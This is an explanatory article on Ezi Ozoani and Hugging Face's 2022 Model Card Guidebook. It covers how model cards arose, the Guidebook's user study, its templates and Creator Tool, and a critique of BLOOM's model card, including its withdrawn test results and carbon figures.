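# Ezi Ozoani and the Hugging Face Model Card Guidebook

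## Ezi Ozoani, model cards and the 2022 Guidebook

Ezinwanne (Ezi) Ozoani is a machine-learning engineer who worked on ethics at Hugging Face, the company whose website, the Hub, hosts most openly shared AI models. Much of Ozoani's published work there concerns model cards, the documents that developers publish with AI models to explain what a model is, how they made and tested it, what it is for and where it fails. In December 2022, Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell released Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, a set of research and tools for writing them.

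Mitchell had led the original proposal for model cards four years earlier. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes Mitchell as Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist and as the founder and former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI group. Gerchick worked on the Guidebook as an intern and, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Marissa Gerchick*, now manages data science there, focusing on how automated systems affect civil rights.

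### Ozoani's career and works

Ozoani also worked on model cards as an intern. In *Building out the model card*, Marissa Gerchick wrote to the owner of a heavily used model and offered to add optional sections to its card. The message gives the names "Marissa & Ezi" and describes both as research interns. By December 2022, in a paper the two wrote with others, only Gerchick was footnoted as an intern. In a 2023 conference programme, pretalx's *Ezi Ozoani*, Ozoani uses the title "research engineer" and lists interests in applied AI, quantum machine learning and ethical and inclusive practice.

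People who worked on ethics at Hugging Face met in an open group called the "Ethics and Society regulars". In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022), Mitchell wrote on the group's behalf that it was critical that they were not a dedicated team, because everyone in a company has to share responsibility for the ethical stakes of its work. The group also chose to reason project by project rather than publish one general list of values. Hugging Face's profile page *Ezi Ozoani* shows that Ozoani belongs to Society & Ethics, the group's counterpart on the Hub. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023), the regulars listed safeguards that included thorough model cards for the most-downloaded models, a button for reporting harmful models, and licences that restrict use.

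Most of Ozoani's public work from these years has several authors:

- July 2022: the model card for BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters, from the BigScience research collaboration. Ozoani is one of the card's many authors.
- December 2022: a paper on measuring datasets.
- 20 December 2022: the Guidebook, with a launch post titled "Model Cards: Introducing HF Model documentation tools". The date comes from Schölzel (2024), in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*; the post's byline names Ozoani first, with two others.
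- August 2023: a talk on AI documentation at EuroSciPy, a European conference on scientific computing in Python.
- February 2024: a study of 32,111 model cards by Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What’s documented in AI?*, with Ozoani as a co-author.
- 26 February 2024: a joint post on watermarking AI output.

*Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should describe their data with numbers calculated from the data itself, such as the variety of its vocabulary or the distance between two collections of images. Developers could use these numbers to compare sources before training on them and to make documentation more precise. Hugging Face's *AI Watermarking 101* (2024) covers ways to hide a recognisable pattern in generated images, text and sound. Its nine authors conclude that watermarking is useful against deception but not foolproof.

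In April 2025 an event page, AI Accelerator Institute's *Ezi Ozoani*, still listed Ozoani as "ML & Ethics Research Engineer" at Hugging Face. Later sources place Ozoani in finance but give different job titles. AI Council's *Ezi Ozoani*, an undated speaker profile, lists Ozoani as co-founder and chief technology officer of Aethon, which builds trading systems with reinforcement learning (training software by rewarding good outcomes). According to the profile, Ozoani also led ethics and red-teaming work at Hugging Face (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and worked with the EU's AI Office on its Codes of Practice. Bacudo (2026), in *George Kailas launches Aethon Fund with USD $50 million*, reported in July 2026 that Ozoani was becoming head of AI at the hedge fund, with Kailas as founder and Dave Lauer as chief technology officer. Neither source dates Ozoani's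 departure from Hugging Face, which happened by July 2026 and probably after April 2025.

### What a model card is

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, nearly all of them then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Organisations were already using trained models in medicine, hiring, education and policing, but had no standard way to report how well a model performed or for whom. People tended to discover a model's faults after its release, when those faults harmed them. The paper gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab whose face commercial recognition systems failed to detect. She and other researchers went on to show that the errors of such systems fell disproportionately on groups such as darker-skinned women.

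Older industries had dealt with the same problem. Electronics makers supply datasheets that give a component's performance under different test conditions, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results by age, race and gender. Hugging Face's *THE LANDSCAPE OF ML DOCUMENTATION TOOLS* names two schemes for documenting datasets that came just before model cards and inspired them: Data Statements, by Bender and Friedman, and Datasheets for Datasets, by Gebru and colleagues. Both describe the data that goes into a model, while a model card describes the trained model and can point to a datasheet for details of the data.

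The 2018 proposal is for a record of one to two pages with nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, date, version, type, licence and an address for questions
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups of people, the equipment and the surroundings across which results may differ
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
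- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues let developers adapt the model card's sections to the model and its readers. They do not require companies to disclose proprietary training methods, and they accept that a full account of the training data may be impossible. This flexibility made model cards easy for companies to adopt, but it also means that a very thin document can pass as a model card.

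The authors were more demanding about test results. They wanted disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for different groups or conditions, and they also wanted results for combinations of groups. They illustrated this with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman, claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges answered that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so a count by sex and a count by race could each look acceptable while the company hired no Black women.

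An invented card makes the format concrete. Suppose a city housing office trains a text classifier that reads tenants' emails and flags urgent repairs.

> **Model details:** The office's data team built repair-sorter version 1.2 (March 2026) on an existing multilingual model. Questions go to the team's shared inbox. **Intended use:** The model puts emails in order for staff who will read all of them. Closing a request that no person has read is out of scope. **Training data:** The team trained the model on 40,000 emails from 2021 to 2024, nine in ten of them in English. **Evaluation data:** The team tested it on 250 emails from 2025 that two repair managers judged urgent. **Metric:** The team measured the share of urgent emails that the model flags. They minded misses more than false alarms because a miss can leave a tenant without heating. **Caveat:** The model misses most short emails in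 Polish, so staff should read those first.

The card's quantitative section would then hold a small table of how many urgent emails the model caught:

| | Long emails | Short emails | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 114 of 120 (95%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Polish | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| All | 138 of 150 (92%) | 84 of 100 (84%) | 222 of 250 (89%) |

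An office that saw only the 89% in the corner of the table might buy the system and stop worrying. The row for Polish is concerning, and the column for short emails is slightly concerning, but only the cell for short Polish emails shows that the classifier misses twelve out of twenty urgent messages. Twenty emails is a small sample, which is a good reason to print the counts beside the percentages.

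Real tables of this kind are harder to make because someone has to decide who belongs in which row. For race and gender, Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves or, failing that, stating clearly in the card that the labels are an observer's impression. They concede that it is not always clear whether a dataset should include such labels at all. Their paper includes complete cards for two models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

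### How the Hub stores a card

Every model on the Hub has a repository, a folder that holds its files. If the folder contains a file named README.md, the website displays that file as the model's card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the company's instructions for developers, divides the file into a block of metadata at the top and ordinary text below. For the invented classifier the block might read:

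```
---
language:
  - en
  - pl
license: apache-2.0
pipeline_tag: text-classification
base_model: example-lab/multilingual-base
datasets:
  - housing-office/repair-emails
---
```

Software reads these lines. The language and task entries let visitors find the model by filtering the Hub's catalogue, and the task entry also determines the page's interactive demo. The page shows the licence, and the dataset entry produces a link to the training data if the Hub hosts it. The base-model entry links the classifier to the model its makers started from, so visitors can trace which models derive from which. Other entries can hold test scores in a structured form, point to a newer version, or put a warning screen in front of a model unsuitable for some audiences. A developer can edit the block by hand, through a form on the website or from a Python program.

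The developer can write anything below the second row of hyphens, using Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and lists. In the invented card, the ban on closing unread requests, the reason for the choice of metric and the warning about Polish would all go here, and these are what make the card worth reading.

Model owners have more reason to complete the metadata than the prose. A model with no language entry drops out of searches filtered by language, so its owner has a reason to add one. Leaving out the paragraph on limitations has no such effect. Many programming libraries also write some of the metadata automatically when a developer uploads a model, so a repository can have a valid README.md that says nothing about risks. Hugging Face allows this. The 2022 newsletter mentioned "documentation requirements" that staff had introduced as the site grew, but *Building a model card*,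 part of the company's course for developers, strongly recommends a card without describing it as a condition of publishing.

People can suggest improvements to other developers' model cards on the Hub. In their message to the model owner, Gerchick and Ozoani proposed a pull request, a suggested edit that the owner can accept or refuse. This approach can repair the cards of popular models one at a time, but improving the rest required making cards easier for developers to write.

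### What the Guidebook contains and what it is for

The Guidebook has six parts, and half of them are aids to writing:

- an updated template, which Hugging Face distributes with its Python library for the Hub
- an annotated copy of the template, with directions for each section
- the Model Card Creator Tool, a web form for people who do not program, which also helps a team share out the sections
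- a user study of how people use model cards at Hugging Face
- a landscape analysis, which surveys other ways of documenting data, models and whole AI systems
- an appendix

In the appendix, Ozoani and colleagues collected reference material, including cards for large language models such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and BLOOM. They also listed seven existing tools for generating cards, including one from Salesforce, one for Google's TensorFlow software and one from a collaboration that involved the US Census Bureau. A web form for making cards was therefore not new in 2022. Unlike most other toolmakers, Hugging Face could offer a form and template that fed directly into the site where developers were already publishing their models.

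The larger aim of Hugging Face's Guidebook was to make the model card a boundary object. The term comes from the sociology of science, and the Guidebook uses it to mean a single document that people with different backgrounds and goals can all use. The readers it names include developers, students, policymakers, ethicists and people affected by a model. The 2018 paper named a similar range of readers, from engineers comparing two models to members of the public who might use a card to seek a remedy for harm.

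The authors admit that it is difficult to write one document for so many purposes, and the housing office example shows why. An engineer who wants to reuse the classifier looks for the base model and the test conditions. The head of the office wants to know whether staff can safely read fewer emails. A tenant whose message about a broken boiler was not flagged needs to learn, in plain words and perhaps in Polish, that a machine sorted the message and whom to ask about it. Adding a paragraph for any one of them makes the card longer for the other two, and a few such additions would push it past the original two-page limit.

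Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell wrote that model cards "have the potential to serve as boundary objects", and called their work a snapshot and one perspective among several. Before they could design a template for different groups of readers, they had to find out what those readers wanted from a card and what earlier documentation already gave them.

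## Deciding what a model card should contain

Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell based their list of sections on documentation schemes that other researchers had published, cards that developers had already posted on the Hub, and a survey of eight people.

### Other ways to document an AI system

For its landscape analysis, Hugging Face generally included a scheme if it documented some part of a machine-learning system's life and came with a reusable template. The list has sixteen entries: seven for data, four for models and methods (general techniques for building models), and five for whole systems. Hugging Face warns that the groups overlap and that the list is incomplete. It also applied the template rule loosely, since one entry, ABOUT ML, is a multi-year initiative to develop documentation practices.

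The schemes differ mainly in what they document, and each leaves something out. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) want dataset creators to record who funded the dataset, how they collected it and what they paid any crowdworkers. If the data concerns people, the creators also state whether those people knew about the collection, agreed to it and can withdraw their consent. A model card's section on training data rarely covers this much. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while an awkward answer can still change their plans, so they oppose automating the process. But a datasheet doesn't include results for models later trained on the data.

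A model card does give such results, but an engineer who reads that a model fails on small objects still has to find out how to fix it. Adkins, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022) proposed method cards for this purpose in *Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency*. They compared a model card to the nutrition information for a cooked meal and a method card to the recipe. Their example covers a technique for finding traffic lights in street scenes. Such detectors tend to miss red lights near vehicles because the lights look like tail lights, so the card's advice is to add such scenes to the training data, or to detect the cars first and mask them. This advice applies to any model built with the technique, but it cannot replace test results for the particular model someone is about to use, and it is little help to readers who are not engineers.

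Many products combine several models. A service that ranks posts may use one model for text, another for images and a third for video, along with ordinary software and human reviewers. Even with a good card for every model, a reader might not know how the parts fit together. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Procope, Cheema and colleagues proposed system cards, which contain a diagram of the parts, links to the individual model cards and a walk-through of one example input. They acknowledge that a system card needs revising whenever a team retrains or replaces a component, and that too much detail could help attackers.

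*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) addresses what happens after release, when some systems change the data that they later learn from. Predictive policing software, for example, can direct patrols to areas with many recorded arrests, where the patrols then make more arrests. In a Reward Report, designers record what a system optimises for, what they expect it to do and what evidence would prove them wrong, and they keep updating the report while the system is in use. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a new model card for each version would not be enough, partly because model cards do not record why the designers chose a learning algorithm or what they expected from it. But somebody has to keep watching the system, which is difficult for a developer who uploads a model for strangers to use.

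For the invented housing office from the previous section, the five documents might divide the work like this:

| Document | What a reader could learn from it | What the reader would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Tenants did not know that the office would train software on their emails | How many urgent emails the classifier misses |
| Model card | The classifier misses most short urgent emails in Polish | How to correct this |
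| Method card | How to train a classifier to handle short texts in several languages | How well this classifier handles them |
| System card | A spam filter removes some emails before they reach the classifier | How tenants will react to the system |
| Reward Report | Tenants have started to write "urgent" on every email, and false alarms are rising | How the classifier compares with a rival on the same test |

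The landscape analysis was useful for deciding what a model card could cover and what it could leave to another document. It is weaker evidence of which sections people need, because its table describes each scheme in the words of the people who made it and does not compare how well the schemes worked.

### Headings in popular cards

When Ozoani and colleagues wrote the Guidebook, the Hub held 101,041 models, and most downloads came from the top 200. They concentrated on large language models that already had cards, sorted them by downloads and noted which sections recurred. Developers choose their own section names, so the authors grouped sections by theme and matched each group to the most common headings, using the BLOOM card as a guide. To take an invented example, sections called "Known issues", "Caveats" and "Limitations and bias" could all go under one standard heading.

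According to Hugging Face's landscape analysis, these headings came mostly from the top 200 models, but the company's *User Studies* gives the number as about 100. Even 200 is only about one in 500 models.

There is a good argument for starting with popular models, because their cards are the ones most people see. In a snapshot from October 2022, Liang and colleagues found that only 42.8% of the Hub's models had cards, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) closely examined 18 popular models' cards. Seventeen contained sample code, sixteen linked to the project's code on GitHub, and twelve mentioned intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The sample probably makes popular models' cards look better than they are, since its median card was about 1,040 words long, more than twice the median for the popular groups it came from.

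Popular model cards are a poor guide to what is missing. The Guidebook notes that subsections on risks were largely absent from the passages on limitations and bias collected from the Hub. A template that copied only the most common headings would have had the same gap. The focus on language models was another weakness, because developers of image or speech models may need to report other things.

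### What eight people said about reading and writing cards

Hugging Face then tested a draft structure on eight people. It lists their jobs as two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer for technology and regulatory affairs, a developer advocate, an executive assistant, a monetisation lead, a policy manager and AI researcher, and a research intern. Liang and colleagues later called this Hugging Face's "internal user study", so the respondents probably worked there. Their jobs varied widely for such a small group, but nobody represented people affected by a model, whom the Guidebook names among a card's readers.

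The respondents ranked the sections of a card from 1 to 10 by the order in which they would read them, the order in which they would write them, and how easy each was to write. The section on bias, risks and limitations came second in both reading and writing order. Respondents agreed that this section and the one on uses were the hardest to write.

The second place of bias, risks and limitations in the reading order is weak evidence of the section's priority. Respondents generally said they would write the sections in the order the survey listed them, and their reading order was similar. Bias, risks and limitations also came second in the writing order, so the section was probably near the top of the survey's list. Shuffling the list for each respondent could have reduced the effect of the list's order. An open question about what people most needed to know about a model also produced different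 priorities. Three respondents named its task or field, two named its training, and two wanted code showing how to use it. Bias and limitations appear further down the summary, without a count.

The finding about difficulty is more convincing, despite the tiny sample, because respondents named a section near the top of the list as one of the hardest. If they had just worked down the list, they would have ranked the early sections as the easiest.

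Later interviews with 17 developers of generative AI support this finding and help explain it. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that developers tended to document whatever they could easily measure. One tested a model for bias by race, gender and age because a well-known test was simple to run, but did not report how often the model made things up, because few companies published such results. Another thought bias and toxicity "way too hard" to document because, like sarcasm, they vary between cultures. Tang and colleagues point out that researchers do have ways to measure both across cultures, so some of the difficulty comes from what developers believe is possible.

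The same interviews raise doubts about how much readers care about a card's section on bias and limitations. One developer who had written at length about ethical issues never received feedback on that section. Another said that people considered such a section good but unnecessary. Neither account is conclusive, because readers who find what they need in a card seldom write to its author.

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) worked with 16 developers, as readers of model cards, to establish what a useful account of risks requires. The developers wanted risks that were specific to the model, clearly presented, listed in order of importance, tied to real uses and accompanied by steps to reduce them. For a speech recogniser, for example, a general warning about bias is less useful than an explanation of what could go wrong for people in an online meeting it transcribes. The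 researchers then built a tool that drafts such reports from existing model cards and records of real incidents.

When 50 developers assessed a model for use in hiring, 74% preferred the new report to an ordinary card. In another study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals each chose between two models for a media industry task. All three groups preferred the new reports, which also led them to decide more cautiously. The researchers gave people the reports and a decision to make, so the studies did not measure how many would have looked for the risks unprompted. The results are still much better evidence that readers value this section when it is specific than the 2022 ranking is.

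How much people want to know about limits also depends on what they are doing. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), Smith, Chopra and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Participants chose the three kinds of information they would find most useful in a given situation. When the stakes were low, only 12% of users chose limits on what the system should be used for, but 44% did so for a question about health. Among builders, the share rose from 15% to 38% when they had to select a model for a product. The questions concerned information about AI in general, so the answers do not correspond exactly to sections of a card. But they suggest that there may be no single order in which people want to read a card, which is what the 2022 survey was meant to find.

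### Three card formats

The respondents also gave their opinions on three designs. One was the ordinary Hub page for distilgpt2, a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-2. According to Hugging Face's *distilgpt2 Commit History*, a user called Marissa, evidently Gerchick, had submitted a new card for it in May 2022. The card lists the uses that GPT-2's developers had foreseen, such as help with grammar and creative writing, and has a separate section for out-of-scope uses. Respondents found the page concise, complete and readable, but disagreed about its collapsible sections. Some wanted risks and limitations placed with the out-of-scope uses.

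An interactive card by Nazneen Rajani, another researcher at Hugging Face, did worse. A few people really liked it, but most found it overwhelming, and several suggested offering it to advanced readers as an extra layer on top of a basic card. The remaining design, by Ozoani, was a semi-interactive card with its sections in columns. Several respondents found this overwhelming too, though less so than Rajani's, and several disagreed with the layout. Two of the three designs came from people running the study, which could have made colleagues more polite, but they still criticised Ozoani's.

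*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), a larger study from the same year, had a very different result for interactive cards. The researchers, who included Rajani, first consulted ten experts and then built a working card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Readers could type in their own sentences, dispute the model's answers and see how it performed on text about different groups of people. The researchers showed the card to 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in the field. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand than an ordinary one, and only four complained of too much information.

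Some of the difference may come from how people were introduced to the two cards. Crisan and colleagues gave each analyst a demonstration during an hour-long interview, and their card had less jargon and hid technical details until the reader opened them. Participants preferred this card, with or without its interactive parts, to the ordinary one. This suggests that the order and wording of the information mattered at least as much as the interactivity. The preference also fits with the views of the Hugging Face respondents who wanted a basic card first and more advanced material in a separate layer.

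### Complaints and what followed from them

In Hugging Face's *Appendix*, the authors reproduce the respondents' full answers, including what they disliked about model cards. These comments are probably the most useful part of the survey, because one person can identify a real fault even if eight people cannot establish how common it is. Each complaint supports a design choice:

| Complaint | Choice that it supports |
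|---|---|
| Some cards are empty, and good ones take a long time to write | Suggested text, so that writers do not start from a blank page |
| Cards often lack the licence, which customers need | A fixed place for the licence |
| One card mixes information for researchers, engineers and everyone else | Separate views for different readers |
| Every developer arranges cards differently | A standard set of headings |
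| Developers may not know about their own model's biases | Tests and corrections contributed by other people |

The authors noted that the comments on format and writing time supported a standard layout and tools to automate some of the work. They also concluded that users care a great deal about licences, especially whether they can legally use a model for a given task.

The problem of mixed readers is harder to solve with headings. The authors suggested switches that would let each reader choose a view. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a later design of this kind for test results, developed from interviews. Regulators and other non-technical readers see a plain-language summary by default, while specialists can open a second view showing how the testers calculated the scores. Interviewees were generally positive about it. But a second view helps only people who know the document exists,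 and Smith and colleagues found that 32% of users of generative AI had heard of or used model cards, compared with 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers.

The Guidebook also concludes from the survey that one person should not usually write the whole card. Often only the developers can supply the technical specifications, while people who work on ethical issues are generally better placed to advise on those. The section on bias, risks and limitations, which respondents found hardest to write, needs contributions from both groups.

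## Writing a model card, with BLOOM's as the example

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, which contains the Guidebook's instructions for each heading, splits the writing between three roles. The developer writes the model's code and runs the training. The "sociotechnic" analyses how technology and society affect each other over the long term, and could be a lawyer, an ethicist, a sociologist or a rights advocate. The project organizer understands the model's overall scope, can roughly fill in every part of the card and acts as the contact for later updates.

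| Role | Sections that need this person | Sections where this person can help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training procedure, technical specifications, test results | Limitations, design of the tests |
| Sociotechnic | Bias, risks | Out-of-scope use |
| Project organizer | Model details, uses | Training data, citation, glossary, card authors, contact |

One person can fill more than one role, and someone who uploads a model alone has to fill all three. The template marks the training procedure and technical specifications, which only a developer could write, as optional. It does not mark bias, risks and limitations as optional, so a lone developer's card is incomplete without the section for which Hugging Face considers a sociotechnic necessary.

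### Uses, biases, risks and limitations

The template has separate sections for three kinds of use. Direct use means using the model as it is. Downstream use means fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular task) or building it into a larger product. Writers use the out-of-scope use section to describe foreseeable misuse and tell people what not to do with the model.

For the invented housing office, sorting the inbox is a direct use. Retraining the classifier on another city's tenant emails would be a downstream use, and the first office's test results would no longer reliably show how well it works. The ban on closing unread requests belongs under out-of-scope use.

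Hugging Face defines a bias as a stereotype or a difference in performance between groups of people. A risk is a social problem the model might cause, and a limitation is a likely failure that people can address by following the card's recommendations. The classifier's bias is its weaker performance on Polish emails. One risk is that staff stop reading before the end of the sorted list and leave a family without heating. A limitation might be that the classifier ignores photographs, so staff should open attachments themselves.

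Hugging Face accepts that the categories can be inseparable. The failure on short Polish emails is a bias, but also a limitation because staff can work around it by reading those emails first. The definition of a limitation also leaves out failures that nobody knows how to fix, which are the ones readers most need to know about.

### Test results, emissions and names

For the evaluation section, writers first name the factors likely to change how the model behaves, then choose metrics, and then report results for each factor. This order is sensible because an office that names language and length as factors before testing knows it has to collect enough short Polish emails. The template also has room for a plain summary of the results for general readers.

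Hugging Face calls equal performance across groups "fair", but asks writers to decide which errors matter most for the model's use. That choice can change whether a model counts as fair. For example, a classifier might raise false alarms equally often in both languages but miss far more urgent emails in Polish. Hugging Face recommends disaggregated evaluation in its instructions, but acknowledges that developers most commonly use this section for overall benchmark scores.

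The environmental section has fields for the type of hardware, the hours used, the cloud provider, the region and the carbon emitted. The hardware and hours give a rough estimate of the electricity used, and the region determines how much carbon was emitted per unit of electricity. Hugging Face links to a calculator for developers who have not measured their emissions.

The card's author and contact sections come near the end. Hugging Face describes the list of authors as a source of "recognition and accountability" but makes it optional. The contact section is required, but a shared inbox would satisfy it, so a complete card need not name anyone who wrote it.

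### Additions after 2022

Most of these fields were there from the start. Hugging Face's code for the Model Card Creator Tool already has fields for the three kinds of use, bias and risks, test factors, emissions, and the card's authors and contact. BOINC AI, a platform that copied the Hub's instructions, still has an older version of the annotated template, with no line for funders, no definitions of bias, risk and limitation, and no societal impact assessment.

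The societal impact assessment is an optional passage on how developers tested a model for harms to society. Its suggested questions cover children's safety, intimate images made without consent, and violence. In 2024 or 2025, *Update model-card-annotated.md*, an edit in the Hub's documentation project, hub-docs, shifted these questions from whether a model could do something harmful to whether anyone had evaluated the risk. The editor proposed the change because most image generators that can produce partial nudity can produce something that might qualify as an intimate image. How worried people should be depends on how easy such images are to make and how realistic they look.

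A December 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* includes the assessment but no link to a release checklist. By September 2026, the page opened with a link to a checklist of essential steps for publishing a model, so Hugging Face added the link at least three years after the Guidebook.

### The Creator Tool and its suggested text

According to the history of Hugging Face's *Model_Cards_Writing_Tool* (2022), Ozoani put the Creator Tool online on 3 October 2022, eleven weeks before the Guidebook came out. Hugging Face's file list shows fourteen form pages, each for one part of the card, and another page for checking progress. The tool puts each answer into the matching blank in the template, so text typed under "out-of-scope use" appears beneath that heading in the finished card.

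The code also contains an abandoned attempt to give different readers different views, an idea the authors had considered after their survey. It had settings for legal readers, researchers and technical beginners, each of which left some sections open and folded the rest behind a line reading "Click to expand". Only the researchers' setting left the section on limits and risks open, so legal readers and beginners would have had to click to see it.

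The tool supplies suggested text for the bias, risks and limitations section, which survey respondents found hardest to write. Hugging Face explains that the authors collected passages on limitations and bias from cards already on the Hub and grouped them by model type. They favoured wording that recurred in the cards of heavily downloaded models, and added ideas from colleagues and further research. A writer who does not specify a model type gets a default text.

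This saves effort, but text written for every classifier can describe only what classifiers have in common. The housing office could accept a warning that its model may reproduce stereotypes and never discover the model's trouble with Polish. The suggestions also make a completed section weaker evidence that anyone considered that particular model's risks.

Another kind of automation scans the individual model. The pull request from giskard-bot, *Add "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" section to model card*, contains a risk section generated from such a scan, with a warning to the owner that the results may include false positives. A scan can find a specific weakness only if its makers included a test for it, and a general-purpose scan might well not test short emails in Polish.

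Ozoani and colleagues wrote that the suggested text increased the number of model cards, but they gave no figure. They had also used the templates to generate cards for the 200 most-downloaded models, so some of the increase may have come from those cards. Schölzel found that cards grew longer from about mid-2023 and suggested that the Guidebook and its tools "may (or may not)" be the reason. The increase in length began around six months after the launch, so the connection is hard to judge.

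The tool was still running in September 2025, but Hugging Face's file history shows no changes to its section pages since late 2022. The form probably had no field for funders and no societal impact assessment at that point.

### How BigScience wrote BLOOM's card

The template was based partly on the card that BigScience (2022) published with BLOOM. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, which had 30 working groups. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) describes how participants from several groups wrote the card together "live". They discussed each section in turn, then divided it according to the distinctions that had come up.

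The card lists 28 authors, ordered roughly by date and by time spent. Ozoani is fourth, after Margaret Mitchell, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite, and Gerchick is fifth. Ozoani's position suggests early or substantial work, but the order mixes two criteria, so it doesn't show Ozoani's exact share.

The section on uses is the card's best part. After direct and indirect users, BigScience lists "others affected": people the model's text refers to, people exposed to its outputs or to decisions based on them, and people whose original work is in the training data. It recommends that BLOOM's users give affected people a way to respond, such as an email address. Much of the template's structure comes from the card, including the headings for direct, downstream and out-of-scope use. The template's introduction to uses mentions affected people, but the template has no separate blank for them.

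BigScience also rules out high-stakes uses, with examples specific enough to apply. They include using BLOOM in medicine, law, politics or finance, and scoring people for jobs, education or credit. The card's glossary defines "high-stakes settings" to include those classed as high-risk in the European Union's proposed AI Act, and its entry for personal data refers to laws in the EU, South Africa and China. The EU has since adopted the AI Act, but a copy of the card from August 2026 still lists it as a proposal.

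BLOOM's licence contains 13 restrictions on how people may use the model. BigScience based them on the intended uses and limitations in the model card, together with its ethical charter. Anyone who breaks one of these restrictions also breaks the licence, whereas an ordinary model card only gives advice.

Even this careful section contradicts itself, listing question answering and summarisation among BLOOM's downstream uses but placing factual content and reliable summaries out of scope. BigScience may have meant that researchers can study how the model summarises as long as nobody relies on the summaries. A developer skimming the list of downstream uses could easily miss that distinction.

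The list of risks is much more general. BLOOM may contain stereotypes, generate hateful language, state falsehoods as facts or lead people to think it is conscious. These risks are worth knowing, but nearly all would apply to any large language model of the time.

### Corrections made in public

Because the card is a file in a repository, some of its revision history is visible. In a pull request from May 2022, a user called meg, evidently Mitchell, replaced the version dated 23 May with one dated 25 May, which put the cost of training at the equivalent of $7–15 million. By the version of 6 July, the estimate had fallen to $2–5 million in cloud computing, even though it explicitly included preliminary experiments. Neither version shows the calculation, so readers can't tell why BigScience lowered the estimate.

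A smaller correction changed the warning about false statements. In May, the card described BLOOM's output as content that appears factual "but is not correct", which taken literally means the model is always wrong. The later version reads "may not be correct".

The most serious correction was to the test results. According to a warning in the card, the section used to contain many more results, but they were incorrect and BigScience had released them without the approval of its evaluation working group. The warning, which also says BigScience is fixing the evaluations, was still there in August 2026, more than four years after BLOOM's release. BigScience was right to leave a notice instead of quietly deleting the numbers, but its division of labour had failed where a mistake mattered most, because the people responsible for the tests had not approved the results in the card.

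Apart from training statistics, the remaining results concern only computer programming. BLOOM solved 15.5% of a set of Python problems with one attempt at each, and 57.2% with a hundred attempts at each. The card lists human language as a factor likely to change the model's behaviour, with English and Yoruba as examples, but gives no separate result for either.

This is a large omission for a model promoted mainly for its range of languages. The card opens by saying that BLOOM can write coherent text in 46 languages that people can hardly distinguish from human writing. According to *BLOOM*, the training data held about 485 gigabytes of English but only 170 kilobytes, roughly one short novel, of the southern African language Chitumbuka. The model may have learned something from related languages, but only tests in Chitumbuka could show how much. *BLOOM* also reports tests of translation,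 summarisation and other tasks, so some of the missing evidence exists, but readers have to follow a link from the card to find it.

### The missing carbon figure

In May 2022, BigScience promised in the card to add figures for electricity use and carbon emissions once training was complete. It expected training to end in July. In the copy from August 2026, both entries still read "Forthcoming".

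The figures had been public since 3 November 2022, when Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, put the final training run at about 50.5 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide. Sasha Luccioni is also the seventh author of BLOOM's card. The estimate starts from the time that the processors ran and the maximum power of each, 400 watts:

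> 1,082,990 hours × 0.4 kilowatts = 433,196 kilowatt-hours
>
> 433,196 kilowatt-hours × 57 grams = 24.7 tonnes

The 57 grams are the emissions from each kilowatt-hour of French electricity, most of which comes from nuclear power. Luccioni and colleagues added 14.6 tonnes for the electricity the supercomputer used to keep its machines switched on, cooled and connected, and 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing the equipment. The template's questions about hardware, hours and region are enough to reproduce only the 24.7 tonnes, about half of the total. A developer who fills in "carbon emitted" should state what the number covers.

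Even BigScience's own publications give different totals. *BLOOM* gives about 81 tonnes, while Luccioni and colleagues give 50.5. Almost all of the difference comes from idle equipment, which accounts for 45 tonnes in *BLOOM*. The 50.5 figure is better documented, because Luccioni and colleagues explain how they measured idle power on the supercomputer, and *BLOOM* refers readers to their work for details.

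Emissions depend heavily on the region where a model is trained. BLOOM's training used about a third more electricity than that of OPT, a model of similar size, but that electricity produced roughly 25 tonnes of emissions, compared with 70 for OPT. *BLOOM* attributes the difference to the French grid. The method in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gave 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80, because of its assumptions about where the training took place and how the electricity was generated. BLOOM's card does state the location, so a reader of the card could have avoided this error.

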